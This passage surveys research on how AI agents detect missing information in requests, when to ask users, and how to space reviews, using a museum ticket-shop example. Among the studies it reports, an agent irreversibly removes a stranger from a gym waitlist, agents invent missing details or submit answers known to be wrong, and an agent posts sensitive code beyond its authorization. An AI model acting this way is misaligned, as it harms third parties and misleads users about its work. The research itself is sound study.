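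Naturally vague issues tend to keep more error messages and code than the shortened ones, so the gaps in the test are probably easier to notice than those an agent would usually meet. A model could also do well at detection by treating any short issue as incomplete. The newest models Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested were Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, both from 2025. Pu and colleagues' later results on software repair include newer models and still show some reluctance to ask. Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, despite the warning in its prompt.

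### Gaps that only the work reveals

Even an attentive agent can't find every gap by reading the request. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMAS*, study tasks in which the evidence for a requirement lies in files, documents or intermediate results. Their benchmark, ProgSpec, gives the agent no user to ask. Its 270 tasks are split equally among planning software changes, solving mathematical problems and answering questions from documents.

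The 1,551 requirements in ProgSpec fall into three levels. An explicit requirement is stated in the request. An implicit one follows directly from the request, as when a task involves log(x − 1) and x must therefore be greater than 1. A latent one takes investigation to find. For example, a request may not mention empty input, but a test already in the project expects an empty result instead of an error. Latent requirements make up 46% of the total.

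In one task, the agent must reject text that doesn't contain a complete calendar date. The instruction seems clear until the agent runs the program on awkward cases such as "yesterday", which contains no day, month or year but which the program turns into a valid date. Under the final answer, such expressions remain acceptable. Someone reading the request would be unlikely to list that case beforehand.

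Song and colleagues recorded when their system first identified latent requirements. Of the requirements it found in the software tasks, it identified 62.0% through feedback from tools and checks, and 24.1% only in the final review of the output. In the document tasks, it identified 82.9% during the main work. These shares exclude requirements the system never found. The results also come from GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and a stronger one might find more requirements earlier.

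The system, RepoMAS, borrows its method from open-source software projects. It keeps a draft of the known requirements and records each discovery as an "issue" with the evidence for it. It then proposes a change to the draft, which a separate check accepts or returns for revision. The system repeats only the work that the change affects. ProgSpec scores the share of requirements that the final answer meets, counting latent requirements three times as much as explicit ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 38.3 alone and 44.7 with RepoMAS. When the researchers left the evidence out of the issues, the score dropped to 27.5, below the model's score alone. The check is unreliable, since 37.5% of the software changes it accepted were bad.

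Newer models make the benchmark much easier. GPT-5.5 scored 92.1 alone and 94.5 with RepoMAS, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 67.5 to 94.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 70.6 to 73.7. The method's advantage therefore varies greatly with the model and was small for the strongest one. But GPT-5.5 also graded the answers and may have favoured its own. Song and colleagues also graded the software tasks on written plans without running any code, and a plan that mentions empty input correctly can still lead to a program that crashes on it.

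### Gaps that earlier work can fill

When a user has worked with the agent before, a detail missing from the instruction may be in an earlier session. *π-BENCH* (2026) simulates five people, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each give the agent 20 tasks in a shared workspace. Every task has hidden intents, which are requirements that the opening request omits. One might be a file-naming convention that the user set several sessions ago.

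The agent may satisfy a hidden intent unprompted, ask a question aimed at it, or do neither, in which case the simulated user states it. Proactivity is the share of hidden intents that the agent satisfies unprompted or asks about. If the museum director had five unstated requirements, and the agent met two, asked about one and left her to supply two, its proactivity would be 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Completeness is a separate score, the share of checklist items the work satisfies. A passive agent can still score well on completeness because the user eventually states every intent.

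The nine models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of their successors. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity, 67.0%, and Opus 4.6 the highest completeness, 67.6%. Kimi K2.5 came close to the highest completeness, with 61.6%, but its proactivity was only 43.1%. The gap between the two measures was widest when the task was to prepare a legal matter for handover to a colleague, where the models averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document but often left the user to point out missing papers and follow-up steps.

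The Proactivity score in *π-BENCH* gives equal credit for asking about a missing detail and for getting it right unprompted, although only asking takes up the user's time. GPT-5.4 both played the user and graded the open-ended items, though audits by experts and other models disagreed with its grading in fewer than 4% of cases. The user's hidden intents exist before each session begins, so the benchmark tests how agents handle intents the user discloses late, not preferences the user forms during the work.

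To see whether the agents used what they had learned earlier, the researchers ran only the last task in each group of related tasks, without the earlier sessions. Average proactivity fell by 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. Without the history, the agents' work was nearly as complete, but the user had to restate more of the requirements.

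## Deciding whether and when to ask the user

When an agent notices a gap in the museum director's request, it can ask her, look for the answer itself, or pick a value and tell her what it picked. Asking takes up her time and may leave the agent waiting. Looking for the answer takes only the agent's effort, but it fails if nobody has written the answer down. Making an assumption takes little effort at first, but a wrong one takes a lot of work to correct once much of the task depends on it.

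The ticket shop has gaps that suit each option. The current prices are probably in the museum's files, so the agent should look there before asking anyone. It can write the greeting in the confirmation email itself and mention this in its next message, because the director can change a sentence in a minute. But it should ask her whether "timed tickets" should fix departure times as well as arrival times, because only she knows, and the database, the booking page and the printed ticket all depend on the answer.

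Stating an assumption is better than guessing silently because the director can object before the agent builds on it, provided that she reads the message. The tests in this section can't measure how much this helps because they score only the questions an agent asks and the work it finishes, and give no extra credit for stating an assumption.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns a fact before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s, and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is a standard reference. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues turn it into a rule for agents that can ask a user questions.

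They write θ for what the user wants, which the agent can't observe. The agent gives each possibility a probability b(θ), and U(θ, a) is how well action a would suit a user who wants θ. If the agent acts at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over the possibilities θ. For each question q it could ask, the agent goes through the possible answers y, works out the probabilities b_y that it would hold after each one, and calculates what it could then expect. The value of the question is the average improvement:

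VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the answers. The agent subtracts c, the cost of asking, and asks the question with the largest positive remainder. It then repeats the calculation with the new information, and it stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the director wants to fix only the hour of arrival and a 30% chance that she wants to fix both hours. A wrong guess would lead to 120 minutes of rework, and a right one to none. The agent can expect to lose 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes if it builds the likelier version and 84 if it builds the other, so V(b) is −36. After a clear answer it will lose nothing, which makes the question worth 36 minutes. If the interruption takes up 10 minutes, asking has an expected gain of 26 minutes, so the agent should ask.

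A question is not worth asking if the answer would not change what the agent does, however uncertain the agent is. The agent can also make a question less valuable by making a mistake easier to fix. If it gives the database an optional field for the hour of departure, a wrong guess might waste 20 minutes instead of 120. Asking would then save only 6 minutes on average, which does not justify the interruption, so the agent should state its assumption and carry on.

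Many agents use a simpler rule based on uncertainty alone. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. If the agent is equally unsure about the departure time and the email greeting, this rule treats them alike, although a wrong departure time would waste two hours and a wrong greeting only a minute. Agents may not consider the stakes on their own either, since hints about possible damage had little effect on the coding agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*.

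Dong and colleagues tested their rule on four tasks: identifying one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's chat with a doctor, predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shopping online from a request with details removed. The reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times the reward for a correct animal. The researchers compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, or asked until their confidence reached a threshold.

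On the animals and diseases combined, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the rule when each question cost 0.05 points. The best competitor scored 3.65, even though the researchers had picked its settings for that cost. But at a cost of 0.10, the rule scored 1.38 and the best competitor 2.28. At 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule can't do worse on average than acting at once, because it asks only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Unless the low score was chance, the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

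The researchers describe the rule as parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold. But someone still has to set a penalty for each question and a value for each outcome, and an agent building a ticket shop has neither number. The researchers also supplied the candidate questions and limited the answers to fixed choices, so the tests don't show whether an agent can think of a good question. Both models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025.

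### What an interruption costs

The ten-minute figure for an interruption is invented, and the true figure depends on when the interruption comes. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research on people at work. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey showed in 2004 that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and Gloria Mark and colleagues measured in 2008 the burden of recovering from a badly timed one. A question disrupts the director less between two meetings than during a board presentation, but an agent seldom knows which situation the director is in.

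Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, so five questions incur five times the penalty of one. They describe this as a first approximation. For someone who has handed over three days of work, five questions in one message are probably much less trouble than five messages spread over an afternoon. But if the agent waits to send its questions together, the first goes unanswered until the agent has found the fifth, and in the meantime it may build on a guess.

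Asking can also delay the work, but the agent can often avoid this by doing tasks that don't depend on the answer. If the director doesn't reply until the evening, the agent can connect the card payments in the meantime, since they work the same way whatever the tickets look like. Dong and colleagues add that questions can draw out private information and that users should be free to decline them. If the director replies "you decide", she has declined, and the agent again has to choose a value and tell her what it chose.

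### How delay reduces the value

The value of a question usually falls as work proceeds. Gulati and colleagues express this as a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of the answer before the work starts. C(t), called commitment, is the share of the work at time t that already depends on the missing fact. The reasoning is that an answer can't improve actions the agent has already taken and can't undo. The value may fall faster than the bound if fitting the answer into existing work takes a lot of extra work.

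C(t) is defined as the share of actions taken so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, this would make C equal to 1 if the very first action depended on that fact, and any later question would be worthless. It is more sensible to measure C against all the work that will eventually depend on the fact.

In the museum's case, 120 minutes of work are at stake, and VOI(0) is 36 minutes. If the bound is exact, the answer is worth 36 × 0.9 = 32.4 minutes when the agent has done 10% of the dependent work. The interruption takes 10 minutes, so asking saves a net 22.4. At 80%, the answer is worth only 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 minutes, and asking loses 2.8. By then, a wrong guess would already have wasted 96 of the 120 minutes, so the answer could save at most the remaining 24, and there is only a 30% chance that the guess is wrong. Asking breaks even when about 72% of the dependent work is done.

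This calculation assumes that the director will eventually notice a wrong guess and that the only loss is rework. If the shop would otherwise open with the wrong kind of ticket, a question at 80% is worth far more than 7.2 minutes. The result also depends on C, which measures dependent work, not elapsed time, so an agent that asks on the first morning and spends the day on card payments still has a C of 0 in the evening.

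### An experiment on timing

To measure how the value changes, Gulati and colleagues gave agents the missing information at set points, whether or not the agents had noticed it was missing. They used 84 shortened task variants from Pu and colleagues' collection, of which 36 came from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the MCP-Atlas tasks.

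Each model attempted each variant three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 6,048 runs. In one condition the agent received the complete request, and in another it received only the shortened request. In the other five, a message from the user supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the task, for instance that the result should be in CSV, a plain spreadsheet format. The researchers based these percentages on the number of actions the same model needed when it had the complete request. The agents could not ask questions.

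Gulati and colleagues expected missing goals to do the most damage early, because the goal affects every later step. They expected missing input, such as the location of a data source, to matter for longer, because it affects only the steps that use the data and the agent can find some of it by exploring. A missing constraint may go unnoticed until the agent has broken it. The table gives pass@3 for each kind of gap, with the number of task-model pairs in brackets. It leaves out context gaps, which had 17 pairs in total, and constraint gaps on two benchmarks where timing could hardly matter. On TheAgentCompany, no attempt at the tasks with constraint gaps succeeded, and on MCP-Atlas, agents scored only 0.12 on them even with the complete request, the same as with no answer.

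| Missing information | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
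| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Goal information on MCP-Atlas follows the prediction closely. Agents that got an answer at 10% did almost as well as with the complete request, while those that got one at 70% did no better than with no answer. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents told at the start that this meant CSV produced it straight away. When they were told at 50%, most had already built their work around another format and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all had finished in the wrong format.

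Clarification can still help late in a task. In Gulati and colleagues' results for SWE-Bench Pro, clarifying the goal at 90% of the task raised pass@3 from 0.46 to 0.71, clarifying a constraint raised it from 0.56 to 0.68, and clarifying an input raised it from 0.63 to 0.75. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that delaying any kind of clarification past the middle of a task leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The results fit better with what they write later in the paper, that earlier is always better but there is no sharp cutoff after which an answer becomes useless.

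Even on MCP-Atlas, the evidence that late answers do harm is weak. The scores for a late goal answer (0.39) and no answer (0.40) are practically the same, since one more success in 18 pairs adds more than five points. A late input answer fell further below the baseline, at 0.25 against 0.33, but that is a difference of about two pairs.

Software repairs may tolerate late answers because an agent can edit a file again, whereas the commitment bound assumes that it can't undo its work. If the bound held for SWE-Bench Pro, the gain of 0.25 from a goal answer at 90% would mean that less than 40% of the work depended on the goal by then. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the goal affects every step. Late answers may also seem to help because some repairs took the model only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment.

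The tasks were much shorter than multi-day projects. Those on MCP-Atlas took 6 to 20 actions, so an answer given 10% of the way through arrived after the first or second action. But 10% of a three-day project is several hours, and the experiment doesn't show that a question about the goal can safely wait that long. Even the longest software repairs took only 121 actions, far fewer than several days of work would involve. We can learn little about timing from the results on TheAgentCompany because the agents usually failed even when they had the complete request. Newer versions of all four models now exist.

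Late answers also wasted work. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions that the agent took before each answer but did not take when it had the complete request. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero when the answer came at 10% to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On software repairs, their average number rose from 0.7 to 10.4. Some of these actions may have been useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on the wasted work.

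### When agents ask of their own accord

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask the user, running each model for 100 sessions across seven tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asks within the best window, which for questions about goals closes about 10% of the way through.

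The agents' questions were less spontaneous than that suggests, because the prompt warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. The 10% window comes from other tasks. On these tasks, getting an answer about the goal made no reliable difference at any point. The finding that agents ask late is sound, but it is unknown whether or how much asking late hurt their results here. Claude succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked more often, earlier and in more specific terms. Because the models may differ in other ways, it is unclear how much of the gap in success is due to their questions.

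An agent can choose a good time to ask only if it recognizes that it needs to ask. *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests this judgment on 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Experts in the field removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. About 42% of these gaps are missing values, such as the maximum length of a "quick pit stop" in a query that counts them. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

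The agent can put questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies only that the question is irrelevant. The researchers score the questions with two shares. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that targeted a gap. Their harmonic mean is the main score:

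Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. If it asked two questions, each resolving a different gap, it would score 57%. Needless and missed questions both lower this score, whereas tests that only count whether the agent found the gap don't penalize needless questions.

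| Model | Task | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% |
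| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% |

The columns for solved tasks give pass@3. They make the agents' judgment look worse than it is, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it has a 62% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it finds all four in only about 15% of attempts. The two GPT models missed most gaps and asked fewer than two questions per software task on average. Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task. It solved the most of these tasks but had the lowest Ask-F1 on them, 28.2%, because most of its questions missed the gaps. So, at least when comparing different models, a higher Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee more solved tasks.

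Some agents noticed a problem but did not ask the user about it. In 20 database failures, Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong aim, made something up or ignored a known error. In 8 of those, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong.

The choice of tasks also limits how far the results carry over. Elfeki and colleagues kept only gaps that no agent could fill by searching or guessing, and excluded those with a common default, such as how often a program should retry a failed connection. Asking is therefore always correct in this test. Real requests contain many gaps with a sensible default, and for these it is better to state an assumption than to ask.

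In a smaller test on the database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the gaps by asking when it could inspect the database and the business documents, but only 11% when it had just the written request. Most of the difference came from missing values and ambiguous terms, because those look harmless until the agent sees the data. The experiment by Gulati and colleagues supports getting answers early, but an agent often can't formulate the question until it has done some of the work. It should therefore start with the steps most likely to reveal gaps, such as reading the files and checking the data, and postpone those that commit it to a design.

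The software around the model, which supplies its tools and manages its steps, also affects when an agent asks the user. Scale AI's *HiL-Dynamics*, a later diagnostic study, starts from this premise. It ran five of these software systems on these tasks because products like Claude Code and Codex now come with their own.

### Searching again instead of asking

It is usually considerate for an agent to look something up before asking the user, but some agents keep searching when only the user can help. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) test this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese research questions that take an agent several steps to answer. Each question contains one to three points (463 in total) where the wording fits several people, works, versions or criteria, or where the user has a fact wrong. At each step the agent can search, ask a simulated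 user or answer.

In a comparison of 146 ambiguous points, agents that guessed at once were right 56.5% of the time on average. Those that searched repeatedly and then guessed were right 51.9% of the time, and those that searched and then asked were right 93.4% of the time.

The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, and it was reversed for one of the nine models. The agents also chose how much to search, so they may have searched more at the harder points. The safe conclusion is that further searching didn't help. Repeated searches often turn up the same candidates, all of which fit the description, and no web page shows which one the user has in mind. The 93.4% partly reflects the study's design, because the simulated user always has a clue that resolves the ambiguity.

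Searching first does help the agent ask a better question, though. Suppose the director's request mentions "concessions" and the museum's old price list includes reduced rates for students, pensioners and unemployed visitors. After finding the list, the agent can ask which of these rates should apply online, and the director can answer in a few words. Without the list, the agent would have had to ask what she means by concessions.

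The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly without any hint that they might be ambiguous. For the ten models with complete results, a prompt to watch for ambiguity raised average accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions with the prompt, but its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%. Without the prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task. Of those questions, 94.7% were good, but it answered only 12.3% of the tasks correctly, so an agent can be good at asking and still rarely ask. The models spotted factual errors more easily than wording that fitted several people, probably because an error conflicts with the search results.

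### Giving the gaps to a separate agent

An agent may overlook missing information in a request because it is busy with the repair. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, separate detecting missing information from writing the code. They tested this on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, in which the instructions lack important information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, their system resolved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent using the same model. They report that this closes the gap with agents that receive the full instructions. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which is consistent with the value-of-information rule if wrong guesses do more harm on complex tasks.

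The choice of benchmark calls for some caution. Elfeki and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems, and a model that has memorised a fix can fill in missing details without asking. Both set-ups used the same model, so memorisation should affect their overall scores more than the 8.2-point difference between them.

A newer comparison is less favourable to Edwards and Schuster's method. *CONTRA* (2026) first collects many possible questions, then removes those whose answers would not change the program's behaviour. The paper compares the two methods on a benchmark called ClarifyCodeBench, with a limit of five questions and newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that the older method often missed necessary questions because it leaves the model to decide whether to ask. *CONTRA* scored best with all four models.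 An independent test would carry more weight than this comparison, which comes from the paper proposing the method, but the filter directly applies the principle that information has value only if it affects what the agent does.

### Questions that the user can't answer yet

The case for asking early rests on tests in which users already knew the answer. Gulati and colleagues took their late messages from the original, complete tasks, so each simulated user had a fixed requirement from the start and only disclosed it late. Elfeki and colleagues likewise stored an exact answer for every gap. These tests can't show when to ask users who haven't made up their minds, like the shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study who needed an example before they had an opinion.

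If the director has no view on departure times, she may reply that she doesn't know. The agent's probabilities would then stay the same, and the question would have taken ten minutes of her time for no benefit. The agent should therefore multiply the value of a question by the chance that she can answer it. With 10% of the dependent work done, a clear answer is worth 32.4 minutes, so asking is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 31%. The chance is probably much higher for questions about school parties, whose bookings the museum has taken by telephone for years, but it may be lower for the layout of a form she has never seen.

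She may also make up an answer to be helpful. This is worse for the agent than "I don't know", because the formula counts her reply as information about what she wants. The agent becomes nearly certain of her answer and builds on it, but she may change her mind when she sees the draft. Asking her to confirm the answer the same morning won't help much, because she still has nothing to compare it with.

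A rough sketch of the booking page, with and without a departure time, takes the agent a few minutes and gives her something to judge. She is then more likely to be able to answer, and the sketch adds little work that depends on her answer. If she has to wait for the finished shop before she forms a view, acting on her answer will require the most rework. For such choices, the agent does better to show her something early, perhaps at a planned review, and put off the work that depends on her reaction. On the first morning it can still ask about things she certainly knows, such as how school parties currently book and how many visitors the galleries hold.

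## What the agent may decide alone, and when it reports back

A question helps only if the agent knows what to ask and the director knows the answer. Otherwise, she has to see the work. A checkpoint is a planned point at which the user sees the work and can redirect it. Between checkpoints, the agent decides alone.

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These permission prompts guard against harmful commands but reveal little about the goal. The director could approve every command used to build the calendar view and still not notice that she doesn't want one.

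### Five kinds of checkpoint

Having the director approve a plan is the checkpoint that takes the least effort. Before the agent builds anything, she sees a list of the steps it intends to take. She can correct a misreading, such as the idea that tickets fix only the hour of arrival, and remove a step she would never have allowed, such as an email to every past visitor. The interruptions in Baumann and colleagues' data showed that people do react at this point.

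But approving a plan won't bring out wishes that the user forms only on seeing a draft. She may approve the line "build the booking form", which doesn't specify how many visitors the form takes, and ask for group bookings two days later. The plan also contains only what the agent thought of beforehand. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, a benchmark of how agents deal with users, cite a 2025 study of assistants that plan first and then act, and conclude from it that users also need to inspect the intermediate steps to step in before errors spread.

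An early rough version gives the director something to react to, such as pages that look like the shop but have invented prices and no working payment. It can bring out wishes she hasn't formed yet, like the wheelchair slots, and show her that she doesn't want the calendar view. But it doesn't show her what happens behind the pages, so she can't tell that sales never reach the accounting software, or that two visitors can buy the last ticket for eleven o'clock. A draft can also narrow her view, as Fourati and colleagues warn, so two rough versions that differ on the point in doubt may help more than a polished one.

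At a milestone review, the user inspects a finished part, for example by buying a test ticket. This reveals requirements that the work breaks and gives her a chance to mention what has changed on her side. Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, asks for a short record of what has changed, what the agent has verified, what remains and what is blocked, with commands and files as evidence instead of the agent's confidence. If a run can't be reviewed without replaying its whole transcript, he starts a new task from the verified facts. This advice comes from a programmer's own practice, and a museum director can't judge commands, so her evidence might be a link to the test shop and three test sales in the accounts. Because the review happens only after a part is finished, if she discovers there that one order must hold thirty visitors, the agent has to change everything it built on single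 tickets.

A log of assumptions lists what the agent decided because nobody had told it, such as 50 visitors per slot. Chen and colleagues found that some agents recognised a problem with a task but invented the missing information instead of asking the user. An accurate log would show the invention. Other agents never recognised the problem, and a log can't reveal what they missed. The director is unlikely to read two hundred entries, so the agent should start with the decisions that would be hardest to reverse.

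The last kind is a question that does not stop the work. The agent might ask whether school groups must pay a deposit, and add that it will leave deposits out unless it hears otherwise and will start the booking page tomorrow morning. The director then knows the default and how long she has to answer. Like any question, it can only bring out requirements that the agent thought to ask about and that she can already judge. Taking her silence as agreement is harmless for a deposit, which the agent can add later in a few minutes, but would be reckless for opening the shop to the public. If the agent sends several questions, it should number them, because Chen and colleagues saw agents apply an answer to the wrong question.

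### How far apart to place the reviews

A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what the spacing between reviews depends on. Suppose the director reviews the work every T hours and each review takes her c minutes. Divergences, when the work starts to depart from what she wants, occur r times per hour on average. The agent's work from a divergence until the next review is lost, and each lost hour sets her back w minutes, for instance through delay and renewed explanation.

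The reviews cost c/T minutes per hour of work. A divergence is equally likely to start at any moment between two reviews, so on average T/2 hours pass before she sees it, at a cost of w × T/2 minutes. Together:

cost per hour = c/T + r × w × T/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −c/T² + r × w/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

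T* = √(2c / (r × w))

If a review takes 20 minutes, a divergence occurs every 20 hours (r = 0.05) and a lost hour counts as 10 minutes, then T* = √(40/0.5) = √80, or about 9 hours. The table shows the time lost at other intervals with the same numbers.

| Hours between reviews | Review time per hour of work | Expected loss per hour of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 min | 0.5 min | 10.5 min |
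| 4 | 5.0 min | 1.0 min | 6.0 min |
| 9 | 2.2 min | 2.3 min | 4.5 min |
| 24 | 0.8 min | 6.0 min | 6.8 min |
| 72 | 0.3 min | 18.0 min | 18.3 min |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%, so rough guesses for c, r and w will do. An agent that works through the night can't get a review every nine hours. If the director reviews the work at 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., the gaps are 9 and 15 hours, and the total is about 4.9 minutes per hour. With no review until the end of the third day, the total is four times the minimum.

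Because of the square root, the interval between reviews halves when divergences become four times as frequent. It also halves when a review takes 5 minutes instead of 20, so if the agent's preparation saves her that much time, it is worthwhile for her to review the work twice as often.

### Where the spacing rule fails

In the model, a late discovery only wastes time, but an agent can also do something it cannot undo. Xataka's *Un usuario le pidió a su agente de IA que le reservase* relates a case, reported by ABC News, in which a man named Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class at an Australian gym. He asked his agent whether it could improve his place. The agent removed the person at the top of the list to test whether it could, then told Andrew that it had no way of putting that person back. Scheduled reviews would not have helped, because all the damage happened in one step.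 Agents therefore need a checkpoint before any irreversible action, regardless of the review schedule.

The model also assumes that the director notices every divergence when she looks. If she is in a hurry and notices only half of them, each one lasts 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval. The best spacing between reviews then drops from about 9 hours to about 5, and the minimum time lost rises from 4.5 to 7.7 minutes per hour. But a busy person who has to look more often may hurry more, so a shorter review of the points that matter may be better than an additional one.

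Divergences also don't arrive at a steady rate. Near the start, an agent makes most of the decisions that later work depends on, and a draft can prompt new wishes, so the reviews themselves change the rate. Both are reasons to place the first reviews closer together. In the museum's case, she might see a plan after an hour and a rough version the same afternoon, then review the work once a day. The rule also can't replace the value-of-information calculation, because that calculation estimates whether a question the agent already has in mind is worth asking, while regular reviews are for problems that nobody has noticed.

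### Asking before a consequential step

AppWorld-UL tests whether agents stop to check with the user at the right moments. Chen and colleagues took tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify, and altered the request or the app data so that only the user could supply what was missing. The request may have several readings, it may have become impossible (a shirt is out of stock in the size the user wants), or it may still be possible but need the user's approval first (a price has risen sharply). Of the 516 resulting tasks, 306 contain one of these situations and 210 combine two or three.

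In one approval task, the user asks the agent to order some things on Amazon for a forgetful brother, who has already sent the money. The sum doesn't match the price of the items he listed because he left one out, which the agent learns only if it asks. If it places the order without asking, it misses that item.

The simulated user answers only the questions on a fixed list and deflects any others, for example by telling the agent to decide. A run succeeds if the agent passes the task's checks and has asked every question on the list. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 48.6% of all runs. It succeeded on 61.8% of the impossible requests, 60.8% of the approvals and 50.0% of the ambiguous requests, but only 35.7% of the combined tasks.

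GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of runs, compared with 78.1% when it had all the answers from the start and 12.8% when the user refused to tell it anything. Having all the answers meant it did not need to ask anything, so the comparison exaggerates the gain a little. Even so, most of the difficulty seems to lie in dealing with the user rather than operating the apps.

Chen and colleagues chose not to penalise additional questions, because an agent may have a good reason to ask one that isn't on their list. An agent that sought approval before every action would therefore lose nothing in their test, though it would soon exhaust a real user. Elfeki and colleagues' precision score does count needless questions. Chen and colleagues also describe agents that ask a good question, receive a helpful answer and then forget a requirement from the original request, so asking for confirmation can itself introduce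 a mistake.

An approval also needs limits. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an employee who wants to view a company dashboard. Her "yes" covers one request and expires if the agent doesn't use it, and any change to the request needs a new confirmation. The record should state what she saw when she agreed, and the agent must not be able to press the approve button itself. Likewise, a museum director who lets the staff try out the shop has not agreed to open it to the public.

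### A gap in the goal is not permission

When a request leaves details of the task open, the user has delegated those decisions to the agent. Nobody expects the director to choose the names of database columns, for example. But the agent shouldn't assume it has permission to change things outside the task. When the director drops the birth-date field on legal advice on day three, removing it from the shop is clearly part of the job. The same advice probably applies to the birth dates in the museum's old mailing list, but she hasn't asked the agent to change that list, so it should tell her about the list and leave it alone.

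To measure how often agents exceed their authorization, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. For each task they recorded the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions fall outside it. In one, the user lets the agent consult a developer forum about a programming error, and the agent posts a reply containing sensitive code under the user's name. In the test environment, the agent can take either the permitted or the forbidden route and can contact a simulated user at any time.

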